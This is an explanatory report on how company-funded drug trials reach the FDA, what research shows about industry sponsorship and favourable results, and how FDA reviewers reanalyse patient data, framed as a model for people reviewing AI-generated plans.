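# Company-funded drug trials, the FDA's own reanalysis of the data, and what this offers for reviewing AI-generated plans

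## How a drug trial becomes an application for approval

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Approval rests mainly on clinical trials, experiments in which some patients receive the new drug and others receive something to compare it with. The company that hopes to sell the drug usually designs, pays for and writes up these trials. Regulators call this company the sponsor and, once it has applied for approval, also the applicant.

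The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the sponsor, which knows the most about a new drug, also gains the most from its approval. The FDA therefore asks for individual patient records as well as the sponsor's account of them, and its own staff reanalyse the records.

Someone who has to approve or reject an AI-generated plan is in a similar position if they have only the AI system's own summary to go on. The system may have processed hundreds of files and dropped several options along the way, but the person sees only a page or two about the outcome. It is harder to say whether an AI system has anything like a company's stake in approval, but the reader has the same difficulty either way, because the plan and its description come from the same source. This report covers what the FDA's reanalysis has caught, where it has failed, and which parts of it would help someone who reviews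 AI-generated plans. That requires some knowledge of what a trial produces and who writes each piece.

### From the protocol to the locked database

Suppose a company has a tablet that it hopes will prevent second heart attacks. Small early studies went well, so the company plans a pivotal trial, which will provide the main evidence on whether the drug works. Its doctors and statisticians write a protocol that sets out who can join, what they will take and for how long, and what will count as success. In this trial, 2,000 people who have had one heart attack will take either the tablet or an identical-looking placebo for two years, along with their usual medicines.

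The company can take this design to the FDA before it enrols anyone. The U.S. Code's *Title 21* (2011) requires the agency to meet with a sponsor that makes a reasonable written request to agree on the design and size of such a trial. The agency puts any agreement in writing. After testing begins, the agreement can change only if the sponsor consents in writing or the head of the reviewing division finds a substantial scientific issue that bears on the drug's safety or effectiveness.

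The trial includes a placebo group because patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the drug. FDA's *Drug Study Designs*, an information sheet for ethics boards and trial doctors, lists spontaneous change, placebo effects, other treatments and observers' expectations as influences that a trial has to separate from the drug's effect. Randomisation deals with part of this by letting chance decide who gets which treatment. A computer assigns one 58-year-old smoker to the tablet and another to the placebo, so no doctor can steer the healthier of the two towards the tablet.

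Blinding keeps patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. If the two pills look alike, a doctor diagnosing a patient's chest pain can't be influenced by knowing which one the patient took. The FDA's rules on "adequate and well-controlled" studies, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations), call for measures against bias among patients, observers and data analysts. Including the analysts matters because they usually work for the sponsor or for a firm the sponsor pays.

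An endpoint is an outcome that the trial measures, and the primary endpoint decides whether the trial succeeded. Here it is a heart attack, a stroke or death within two years. The company will also measure other outcomes, such as days in hospital. It chooses the primary endpoint first because a trial that fails on that endpoint may still look good on another.

Next, before anyone knows the results, the company's statisticians write a statistical analysis plan that fixes which test they will use, which patients they will count and how they will handle missing data. Under the eCFR rules, the protocol should describe the proposed methods of analysis and the later study report should describe the methods the sponsor ultimately used, so a reader with both documents can see whether the analysis changed. If the protocol has no such description, the sponsor should explain in the report how it selected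 its methods.

Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for a fee, to recruit hospitals and manage the data. At each hospital, the doctors who treat the patients are called investigators by regulators, and their staff record each patient's visits, laboratory values and side effects on a set of case report forms. These forms include only part of the hospital's own chart. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) covers the records that investigators must keep and the inspection of those records, which makes it possible to check the forms.

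Some outcomes need judgement, so a committee of doctors decides whether a patient met an endpoint, a process called adjudication. For example, if a woman has chest pain and a slightly raised blood marker, the committee decides whether she had a heart attack. Ideally, its members do not know which pill she took.

After the last patient has finished, data managers follow up on missing and contradictory entries and then lock the database. Nobody may change the data after database lock, so a clerk who notices a wrong date of death a month later has to request a formal, documented reopening to correct it. The statisticians should learn which patients took the drug only after the lock, because someone who cleans the data while knowing the groups can, on purpose or not, question unfavorable records more than favorable ones.

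### What the numbers look like

Suppose the trial ends with 1,000 patients in each group, and 130 of the placebo patients (13%) and 100 of the tablet patients (10%) had a heart attack or stroke or died. The ordinary test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.035, which means that if the drug did nothing, about 35 of every 1,000 such trials would show a difference at least this large. Researchers by convention call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the company can count this trial as a success.

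However, the trial would have missed statistical significance if the adjudication committee had classed two more chest pains in the tablet group as heart attacks. The count would then have been 102 against 130, with a p-value of 0.051. The totals don't show that the result depended on two judgements among 2,000 patients.

The choice of whom to count can matter even more. In an intention-to-treat analysis, statisticians keep every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop treatment. If a man gives up the tablet after a week because of nausea and has a heart attack a year later, his heart attack still counts in the tablet group's results. If 150 of the 1,000 tablet patients stopped early and had 25 of the group's 100 events, leaving them out would let the company report 75 events among 850 patients, or 8.8% instead of 10%. The tablet would look better, although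 no patient's outcome had changed. People who stop taking a drug are often sicker than those who continue, so dropping them upsets the balance that randomisation created between the groups.

### From the study report to the application

The sponsor or its contractor writes the study report, a long document with the methods, the results and many tables. A much shorter journal article is based on the same analysis. Its authors are usually academic doctors who worked on the trial, often with employees of the sponsor. Professional writers paid by the sponsor sometimes help with the draft.

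The sponsor also puts together the application, which for most drugs goes by the name of new drug application, or NDA. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21* it has to contain "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and effective. The detailed list is in the eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*. Among much else, the applicant has to supply:

- the protocol and a description of the statistical analyses for each controlled trial that bears on the proposed use, and a brief account of controlled trials that it stopped or has not analysed in detail;
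- tables with the data on each patient in each adequate and well-controlled study, except for tables that the FDA agrees in advance it does not need;
- the case report forms of every patient who died during a trial or left it because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone blamed the drug, and including patients on placebo (the FDA can waive this for particular studies);
- the name of any contract research organisation that took over duties in a trial, and which duties;
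- a list of the trials in which the sponsor checked the case reports against the original patient records;
- a summary of the whole application, at about the level of detail of a journal article.

The applicant must also submit any other pertinent information about the drug that it has obtained from any source, so it cannot submit only the favourable trials. It must annotate the draft label, which tells doctors what the drug is for, to link each statement to the supporting material in the application. If the FDA requests more forms or tables and does not receive them within 30 days, it may extend the review.

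The FDA aimed to complete its first review of a standard application in ten months, or twelve if the active ingredient was new to the US market. These goals are reported in *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The company with the heart tablet would therefore wait about a year while FDA reviewers went through its data. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter explaining why it won't approve the application as it stands.

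### The burden of proof

The burden of proof is on the applicant, not the FDA. At first this was only partly true. According to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, the 1938 law required companies to file an application and let the FDA suspend one already in effect if there was new evidence that the drug was unsafe. A worldwide drug disaster in 1961 led to the Drug Amendments of 1962, according to an FDA history. The drug was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Since 1962, an applicant has had to offer "substantial evidence" that its drug works, as well as proof that it is safe.

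*Pfizer Inc v. L Richardson C*, a federal court opinion on OpenJurist, quotes the amended grounds for refusing a drug application. The government can refuse if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, or if there isn't substantial evidence that the drug does what the label claims. Because a gap in the evidence is enough on either ground, an applicant that leaves something out hurts its own application, at least when the FDA notices the gap.

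The statutory definition of substantial evidence, quoted in a law-firm commentary (Mondaq, 2026), requires adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. "Substantial" therefore refers to the kind of study at least as much as the amount of evidence. Under the eCFR rules, uncontrolled studies cannot support a claim of effectiveness on their own, however many there are. The definition also sets no p-value threshold, so a result of 0.035 helps the company with the heart tablet but does not oblige the FDA to agree. The FDA long interpreted the standard as requiring two trials, but since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence, as FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026)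 explains.

A company can lose an approval after receiving it. Under section 505(e) of the act, as it stands in the Social Security Administration's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), the government must withdraw an approval, after notice and the chance of a hearing, if it finds that the application contains "any untrue statement of a material fact". The clause does not mention intent and does not require proof that the drug does harm. If the adjudication committee had settled on 102 events and the company had reported 100, the company could lose its approval years later on that ground.

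The eCFR rules also cover omissions, though less strictly. The FDA may move to withdraw an approval if the applicant left out a report of a trial it sponsored without explaining why, or if the applicant refuses access to its records.

### Three readers of the same trial

Peer reviewers, the experts who judge a manuscript before a journal publishes it, usually work from the manuscript itself. Some journals also give them the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, but reviewers rarely receive patient records. For the heart tablet, they would see 100 events against 130 and a p-value of 0.035. A careful reviewer might ask whether the analysis was by intention to treat, but no reviewer could find the two doubtful chest pains, because the manuscript has only the totals.

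The doctor deciding whether to prescribe the tablet reads the published article, or perhaps just its abstract. Doctors have less material and less time than the peer reviewers had, so they mostly have to trust that somebody else checked.

The FDA receives the protocol, the sponsor's analyses and the data on each patient. Its staff can recount the events, put the 150 people who stopped early back into their group, and read the forms of those who died or dropped out. The FDA also receives the article-length summary, which the eCFR allows it to share with an advisory committee of outside experts who discuss the application in public and vote on it. Some of these experts may therefore depend on the sponsor's account, much as a peer reviewer does. The agency's staff have far more information, but the sponsor assembled it. If a hospital recorded a heart attack in a patient's chart but left it off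 the case report form, the event is also missing from the FDA's data unless an inspector visits the hospital and finds it.

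## Do company-funded trials report better results?

Trials sponsored by a product's maker report favourable results about a quarter more often than trials with other funding. This figure comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of drug and medical device research by Lundh and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The figure is an average over very different trials, and by itself it doesn't show that a company's money changed any result. Trials that test the same drugs for different funders are better evidence of whether it did.

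### The Cochrane review

Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers, each of which compared the results of a group of studies by funder. They did not go through the individual trials themselves. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo (2021) in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

The reviewers combined counts from papers that reported them in a compatible form into a risk ratio, which is the share of company-sponsored studies with a favourable result divided by the share among other studies. If 50 of 100 independently funded trials favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 company trials did. Each ratio has a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, funding may make no difference.

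| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

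The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Four papers are too few to establish their description of the harms results as similar for both kinds of funding. The interval runs from a third fewer favourable reports to almost three times as many, so it is unclear whether company trials understate side effects.

The ratio of 0.83 compares how often conclusions match results in company trials with how often they do in independent trials. If they matched in 90 of 100 independent trials, they would match in only about 75 of 100 company trials. Suppose the heart tablet trial narrowly misses statistical significance, yet the article's last paragraph recommends the tablet. A doctor who reads only that paragraph will think better of the drug than the data support.

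An older review by Lexchin and colleagues, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found an odds ratio of 4.05 (interval 2.98 to 5.51). This result is closer to the other review's risk ratio of 1.27 than it looks, because the two ratios are calculated differently. Odds are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of others, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If 70 of 100 independent trials favour the drug, their odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 4.05 gives odds of 9.45 for company trials, which means that about 90 of 100 favour the drug. The risk ratio is then 90 divided by 70, or about 1.29. It would be higher if a smaller share of independent trials favoured the drug.

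### Why the usual quality checks miss it

Reviewers usually judge a trial with a standard set of questions called a risk-of-bias tool. They check whether chance decided the groups, whether doctors could foresee the next assignment, who knew which treatment a patient was on (blinding), how many patients dropped out and whether the authors reported the outcomes they had planned to. In the Cochrane review, company trials did better than the others on blinding and as well on the other points. Lexchin and colleagues had already reported something similar. Thirteen of the studies they reviewed analysed methods, and none found industry-funded research to be of poorer quality.

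A trial can pass every one of these checks and still contribute to a misleading body of evidence, because the questions are about how the trial assigned, treated and followed its patients. They don't cover whether the company chose a sensible dose of the comparison drug, or whether it ran other trials and never published them.

Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane authors, said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that her key concern was the lack of standard tools that count industry sponsorship as a risk of bias. Sismondo goes further, arguing from the same review that the gap must be bias from industry funding because other funders have no reason to push results in any one direction. The averages alone don't show this, because companies and universities often test different drugs, and the companies' drugs might be better.

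### Rival companies testing the same drugs

The better-drug explanation is easier to check in a head-to-head trial, which compares two active drugs. If drug A is better than drug B, it should tend to win whether A's maker or B's maker pays for the trial.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, suit this kind of check because several competing companies sold one. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) collected 192 trials, published between 1999 and 2005, that compared a statin with another statin or with a different kind of drug. When a trial compared two statins, they called the newer one the "test" drug; otherwise, the test drug was the statin. They usually counted a result as favourable if the test drug did significantly better on at least one primary endpoint and significantly worse on none.

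Companies funded 95 of these trials. Among those 95, after adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds of favourable results were 20.16 times as high when the test drug's maker was the funder (interval 4.37 to 92.98), and the odds of favourable conclusions were 34.55 times as high (7.09 to 168.4).

An odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages, so an odds ratio of 20 does not mean "20 times as often". In an invented example, the test drug's maker funded 60 trials and the drug won 40, so the odds of a win were 40 to 20, or 2. Other companies funded 30 trials and the drug won three, so the odds were 3 to 27, or 0.11. The odds ratio is 18, but the drug won 67% of its maker's trials and 10% of the others, which is less than seven times as often.

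The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because the odds ratio depends heavily on three trials. If the test drug had won four of the 30 trials instead of three, the odds ratio would fall to 13, and with two wins it would rise to 28. The usual 95% interval runs from about 5 to 67. Bero and colleagues also had small groups, which made their estimate imprecise. In the 63 company-funded trials of one statin against another, their odds ratio for favourable conclusions was 77, with an interval from 8 to 750.

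Across all 192 trials, Bero and colleagues found no significant difference in favourable results between industry-funded trials and the rest. Trials with other or undisclosed funding had somewhat higher odds of a favourable result (odds ratio 1.49, interval 0.75 to 3.0). A likely reason is that the makers of both drugs count as "industry", so results that favour one maker offset results that favour the other. Any study that records whether a company paid, but not which one, has this weakness.

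More than a third of the articles named no funder. If companies had hidden their role whenever their own drug lost, the odds ratios would be too high. Bero and colleagues worked out that this could explain the whole difference in their unadjusted figures only if nearly all of the trials with undisclosed funding followed that pattern.

They also cite a 2006 study by Heres and colleagues of newer antipsychotics, drugs used mainly for schizophrenia. The head-to-head trials it covered reached contradictory conclusions depending on which company sponsored them. According to the study's title, olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine and quetiapine beats olanzapine. Each result could hold for some dose or group of patients, but together they can't rank the three drugs. Heres and colleagues did not test whether other differences between the trials contributed to the contradictions.

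### The same pair of drugs with and without the maker

The largest comparison of this kind, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), used more than 500 published, randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. It compared each trial only with others that had tested the same pair of drugs, or the same drug and a placebo. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

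Oostrom's figures for the antidepressant paroxetine show how the calculation works. In trials with the maker's involvement, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded (their depression score fell by at least half), compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, an advantage of two points. The estimated effect of sponsorship for this drug is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points.

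To combine different drugs and rating scales, Oostrom converted the results into standard deviations, a common unit based on how widely results vary. Drugs outperformed their comparisons by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, and sponsorship by the drug's maker raised that advantage by 0.17, or 49%. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, on a base of 24%.

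The effect was largest, at 83%, when Oostrom compared only trials funded by different companies. It was 39% when the comparison was with trials that had no company involvement. This fits the statin results, since a rival company has a reason to want the drug to lose and a university usually doesn't. The effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone, though they made up only about a quarter of the data.

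Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored even if its maker appeared only in an author's conflict-of-interest statement. Leaving those cases out lowered the estimate slightly, to 0.15.

### How a trial comes to favour its sponsor

A company can influence a trial's result before it enrols anyone, through its choice of comparator and dose. Suppose an old drug lowers cholesterol by 30% at 10 milligrams, 36% at 20 and 42% at 40, and a new drug lowers it by 36% at its usual dose. The new drug would look six percentage points better in a trial against 10 milligrams of the old one, equal against 20, and six points worse against 40. All three trials could be perfectly randomised and blinded, but the company can choose to run only the first. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 statin trials, almost all of which compared doses that were not equivalent.

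A placebo is even easier to beat. Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, studied trials of biologics, drugs whose active ingredient comes from a living organism. By the counts in their table, 79 of 116 industry-funded trials had no active comparator, against 17 of 35 other trials. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview that similarly found most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company or another dose of the same drug. A placebo trial may be what a regulator needs, but a doctor can't learn from it whether the new drug is better than the one already available.

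The choice of patients also matters. Oostrom describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression. A 1996 analysis without company sponsorship concluded that it worked better than placebo for mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found St John's wort ineffective for major depression. Critics said the trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's supporters did not expect it to help. The trial's authors criticised the earlier work for using inadequate doses of the comparison antidepressants and blinding that patients may have seen through.

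The endpoint is another choice. A clinical endpoint is something that matters to the patient directly, such as a stroke, while a surrogate endpoint is a stand-in, such as a blood test or a scan. In *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017) examined 509 trials of all kinds from three leading medical journals. They calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of a good outcome on the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group. In drug trials with surrogate endpoints, the ratio was 4.10 when companies paid (interval 2.64 to 6.37) and 1.66 when nonprofit funders did (1.11 to 2.47). With clinical endpoints, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.29, which they did not count as a significant difference.

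The companies' drug trials also used surrogate endpoints more often, in about a quarter of trials compared with 11 of 93 nonprofit trials. However, the two sets of trials tested different drugs for different diseases, so some of the gap may come from what companies chose to develop.

It is harder to show how much the analysis contributes. Company statisticians could make results look better by leaving out patients who stopped treatment, as in the heart tablet example. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado tested for this by recalculating every trial to include all patients, counting missing outcomes as bad ones. The odds ratio for company trials fell from 1.92 to 1.74, which was not a statistically significant change, and stayed well above the 1.33 for nonprofit trials.

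Companies can also change what they report once they have the data. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes discrepancies between trial protocols and published reports, using internal documents on the epilepsy drug gabapentin as the example. But the Cochrane reviewers found no difference in selective outcome reporting between company-funded trials and others, so it is unclear how common such changes are.

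The evidence about unpublished trials is stronger. A drug that lowers blood pressure by two points on average might produce reductions of 5, 4, 3, 0, 0 and 0 points in six trials. If the company published only the first three, readers would see an average reduction of four points, twice the real effect, even though every published number was correct. Lexchin and colleagues found that drug companies' research was less likely to be published than other research, and many unfavourable antidepressant trials appear in regulators' files but not in journals.

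Oostrom tried to measure how much of the sponsorship effect non-publication explains. Company-sponsored drugs were more likely to appear in a published trial if their results were better, and this link was much weaker for other drugs. Adding the 77 unpublished trials with available results reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more trials were missing entirely. The data set had results for only 23% of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones with results, non-publication would explain about half of the sponsorship effect under one assumption about the number missing and about 90% under another. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the margins of error are large.

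The measurable features of trial design, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained only 4% of the effect, with an interval from −38% to 45%. Oostrom's main estimate compares trials of the same two drugs, so it leaves out any advantage companies gain by choosing weak comparators. In a separate analysis, Oostrom found that companies did test their drugs against worse competitors.

If unpublished trials are the main problem, publicly registering every trial at its start should help. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance. Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect after 2005 than before. Registered trials also had a smaller effect than unregistered ones, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level, not at 5%. Other things changed in the same years, including a 2007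 US law that required companies to report results, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

The last opportunity is the wording. Sismondo cites a study of court documents about Forest Laboratories' antidepressant citalopram. The study concluded that company employees had published claims about the drug's efficacy and safety that the trial data could not support. Milder cases are more common. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* examined cardiovascular trials, most of them industry-funded. It found spin, meaning inconsistent reporting or interpretation of the results, in 14% of the trials that had missed statistical significance on their primary endpoint.

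### Could companies just be better at picking winners?

Industry-funded trials may succeed more often because companies drop weak drugs before spending tens of millions of dollars on a late-stage trial. Gazendam and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and it involves no bias. Oostrom's data partly support it, since companies did fund more effective drugs than governments and universities did. But the sponsorship effect of 0.17 remains when the same drugs are compared. Even if good selection explains why Wyeth's drug beat Prozac, it doesn't explain why the drug did so far more often when Wyeth funded the trial.

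Timing could also make company funding appear to improve results. Companies run most of the early trials, and a drug that does well in them by chance is more likely to win approval. Its later results, often from trials with other funders, then fall back towards its true effect. When Oostrom counted only trials published after approval, the sponsorship effect shrank by 15% but remained statistically significant.

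Companies may also run larger trials, which more easily reach statistical significance. With half as many patients and the same event rates, the heart tablet trial would have had a p-value of about 0.14 instead of 0.035, and it would have failed. Larger trials could raise the number of "positive" company trials, but they wouldn't make a drug's measured effect larger. Oostrom found larger effects in company trials, as did Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, and neither study found a significant difference in the number of patients.

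Better methods don't explain the gap either. The Cochrane reviewers found that company-funded trials more often had satisfactory blinding, but in the statin study, well-blinded trials were less likely to favour the test drug. If that holds more widely, better blinding should have made the companies' results less favourable.

### Studies that found little or no difference

Not every study finds this effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of abdominal and general surgery, lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research. Five found a significant link between industry sponsorship and positive outcomes, and six did not. The study of cardiovascular trials that looked for spin also compared the size of treatment effects with and without industry involvement and got a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference. But only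 12% of its trials had no industry funding, so its authors say they may have missed an association.

Gazendam and colleagues also had few independent trials, with only 24 that had a usable result. In their data, 85% of industry-funded biologics trials had a statistically significant primary endpoint, compared with 67% of the others. The gap was 14 percentage points among trials with an active comparator and nine among those with a placebo or no comparator, and neither gap was statistically significant. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from the companies' greater use of placebo. But with so few independent trials, they could easily have missed a real difference.

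Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found a more informative null result outside drug trials. Their odds ratio was 1.44 for company-funded trials and 1.38 for nonprofit ones, with 151 trials in the nonprofit group. This suggests that the funding effect may occur mainly in drug research. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between drug and device studies in how sponsorship related to conclusions, but they had only four papers for that comparison.

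### The most cited trials

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials from those years. Industry had funded 409 of them at least in part, and 364 of those (89%) reached conclusions in favour of the sponsor's product. The share was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost.

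The 89% figure doesn't measure bias. Researchers tend to cite successful treatments, so a list of the most cited trials will contain few failures, whoever paid for the trials. Siena and colleagues also counted a conclusion as favourable if the treatment worked only in a subgroup, or if the trial reported good safety but made no claim about effectiveness. They give no matching success rate for the trials without industry funding.

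Their findings on who handled the data are more useful. Industry analysts took part in the analysis of 280 of the 600 trials and did all of it in 125. Full protocols were available for 92% of the trials funded only by industry, compared with 72% of the others. But outsiders could already obtain data from only one of these 303 industry-funded trials, compared with 15 of the other 297.

The 2025 CONSORT guideline for reporting randomised trials addresses part of this problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks authors to state the funder's exact role in the trial's design, conduct and analysis, because readers need this to judge the choice of comparator and the risk of selective reporting. One of its model examples is from a trial by the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme, which had a role in everything from the design to the writing of the report. Readers can learn from that statement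 who analysed the data, but they can't use it to repeat the analysis.

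## How FDA reviewers check an application against the patient data

FDA reviewers can repeat a company's analysis because they have the patient records as computer files. They check whether the company calculated its results correctly and whether other reasonable choices in the analysis would have changed the answer. Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals in the trial to compare the files with the patients' charts.

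### Advice, filing and deadlines

FDA staff often discuss a trial with its sponsor long before any data exist. In fiscal year 2001 the agency's drug centre, which reviews most medicines, held 1,021 formal meetings with companies, according to *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), a report by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department. At such a meeting, a reviewer might object that two years is too short for the heart tablet trial. The company can still add a third year then, but a later reanalysis can't supply the missing data. The drawback is that the same staff may later judge a trial they helped to design, which became an issue with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

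The FDA has 60 days after receiving an application to decide whether it is complete enough to review. Staff check that the required parts are there and that the data files open and make sense. If too much is missing, the agency refuses to file the application, and the sponsor must fix and resubmit it. The inspector general urged the FDA to reject incomplete and poor-quality applications at this stage because they caused delays later.

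The FDA usually aims to review an application within ten months, or twelve if the drug has a new active ingredient. The goal is four months shorter for priority drugs, which are those that treat a serious condition and would be a significant improvement on existing drugs. A major amendment, such as a new trial report or a major new analysis, can add three months. The FDA had committed to meeting these goals for 90% of applications. A GAO audit of 637 applications from fiscal years 2014 to 2018 found that review times differed largely because the goals differed, which suggests that reviewers take about as long as the deadline allows.

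### From a hospital chart to an analysis dataset

Sponsors submit trial data in formats from CDISC, a nonprofit that sets data standards. *EMA's Q&As on Raw Data from Clinical Trials*, a trade article about the European regulator, names the two main formats. The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) is for the data the trial collected, in standard tables with, for example, one row for each laboratory result. The Analysis Data Model (ADaM) is for values that statisticians derive from those data, such as the number of days until a patient's first heart attack.

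The sponsor also sends the code for the main analyses and a file that defines each variable and explains how the sponsor derived it. Standard formats save time because a reviewer who knows where to find the deaths in one application can find them in the next. They also let reviewers reuse their own programs.

Suppose a 61-year-old woman joined the heart tablet trial on 3 March and was assigned to the tablet. She stopped taking it on 2 May because of nausea and had a heart attack on 12 October.

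| Stage | What it contains about this patient |
|---|---|
| Hospital chart | Admission on 12 October with chest pain, raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and a diagnosis of heart attack |
| Case report form | Last tablet on 2 May; heart attack on 12 October |
| Collected data (SDTM) | The same two dates in separate tables, and the troponin results in a third |
| Derivation rule | Count the days from joining to the first event, with the day of joining as day 1 |
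| Analysis data (ADaM) | First event on day 224 |

A reviewer who doubts the 224 can trace it back through the rule to the two dates in the collected data. An inspector can then trace the date of the heart attack back to the chart.

Suppose instead that the analysis dataset lists her as having no event and ends her follow-up on day 91. The heart attack is still in the collected data, but a reviewer with only the analysis dataset would not know about it. The reviewer looks up the rule that excluded it and finds that the sponsor counted only events within 30 days of the last tablet, which she took on day 61. Such a rule can be sensible in a study of side effects, but in the main analysis it would remove the later heart attacks of everyone who stopped taking the tablet. The reviewer would check whether the rule was in the statistical analysis plan and what happens to the result without it.

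### Getting the same number

In the simplest check, the reviewer runs the planned analysis on the sponsor's analysis dataset. For the heart tablet, the reviewer should get 100 events against 130 and a p-value of 0.035. In a more demanding check, the reviewer writes new code to derive a separate analysis dataset from the collected data. This can catch programming errors, such as omitting every heart attack with an incomplete date.

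If the reviewer's numbers match the sponsor's, the sponsor calculated them correctly, but this is weak evidence that the tablet works. Results based on the 30-day rule would match perfectly, and so would an analysis that left out the 150 patients who stopped early, because the reviewer would be repeating the sponsor's choices along with its arithmetic.

The FDA's *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005) required agency statisticians to go beyond repeating the sponsor's analysis. They had to assess the quality of the data, describe any alternative methods they used, and explain where their conclusions differed from the sponsor's. The template listed problems that might affect a result, including broken blinding, unplanned looks at the data during the trial, many dropouts, and a primary endpoint that changed mid-trial. It also required statisticians to consider well-controlled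 trials that failed to show an effect. Even if a reviewer can reproduce the result of one successful trial, that doesn't settle the matter when two others found no effect.

### The reviewer's own analyses

One kind of reanalysis changes which patients are counted. According to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an older FDA guide to the process, a reviewer may disagree with the sponsor about which patients are "evaluable" and repeat the analysis on a group the reviewer has defined. In the heart tablet trial, the reviewer could put back the 150 patients who stopped early, and could also remove patients who should never have joined, such as people who had not had a first heart attack.

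Sponsors and reviewers have more room to disagree about missing data. Suppose 40 tablet patients and 20 placebo patients moved away or stopped answering the phone, and the sponsor assumed that none of them had an event. The reviewer could instead assume that the missing patients in both groups had events at the placebo group's rate of 13%. That adds about five events to the tablet group and three to the placebo group, making the count 105 against 133. The p-value rises to about 0.053, so the result is no longer statistically significant, even though nobody has found an error.

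This is a sensitivity analysis, in which the statistician changes an assumption and checks whether the conclusion still holds. In a related method, the statistician finds how far the assumption must change before the conclusion fails. Here, two events among the 40 missing tablet patients would be enough if none of the missing placebo patients had one. Two is plausible, since about four of every 40 tablet patients with known outcomes had an event. If it took 30 events to change the conclusion, the missing patients would hardly matter.

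Reviewers can also recount the events that make up the endpoint. Jay Siegel, then head of an FDA review office, explained in the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) that the agency's doctors often re-examined judgements such as the cause of a death. For the heart tablet, whose success depended on two such judgements, they might read the files on every case of chest pain that the adjudication committee considered, ideally without knowing which pill the patient took. They might also count each type of event separately. If the 100 first events on the tablet included 25 deaths and the 130 on placebo included 20, chance could easily explain the difference in deaths, but the reviewer would want to look at every death in the trial before accepting that the tablet helps.

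The fourth common kind looks at subgroups. The FDA's template calls for results by gender, race and age, and by other subgroups, such as region, where relevant. Suppose 20 of 300 women on the tablet had an event, compared with 21 of 300 on placebo, and among men the figures were 80 of 700 and 109 of 700. The tablet appears to do nothing for women, but a test of whether its effect differs between women and men gives a p-value of about 0.4, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. These results wouldn't be enough for a reviewer to conclude that the tablet fails in women or for the company to claim that it works especially well in men.

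Chance can mislead reviewers too, because they choose many of these analyses after seeing the data. If a reviewer ran 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level on a drug that did nothing, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 64%. Likewise, a drug that works but whose trial result has a p-value close to 0.05 will probably fail some analyses if a reviewer tries enough of them. A failed reanalysis is therefore more convincing if the reviewer can explain why its assumption is at least as reasonable as the sponsor's.

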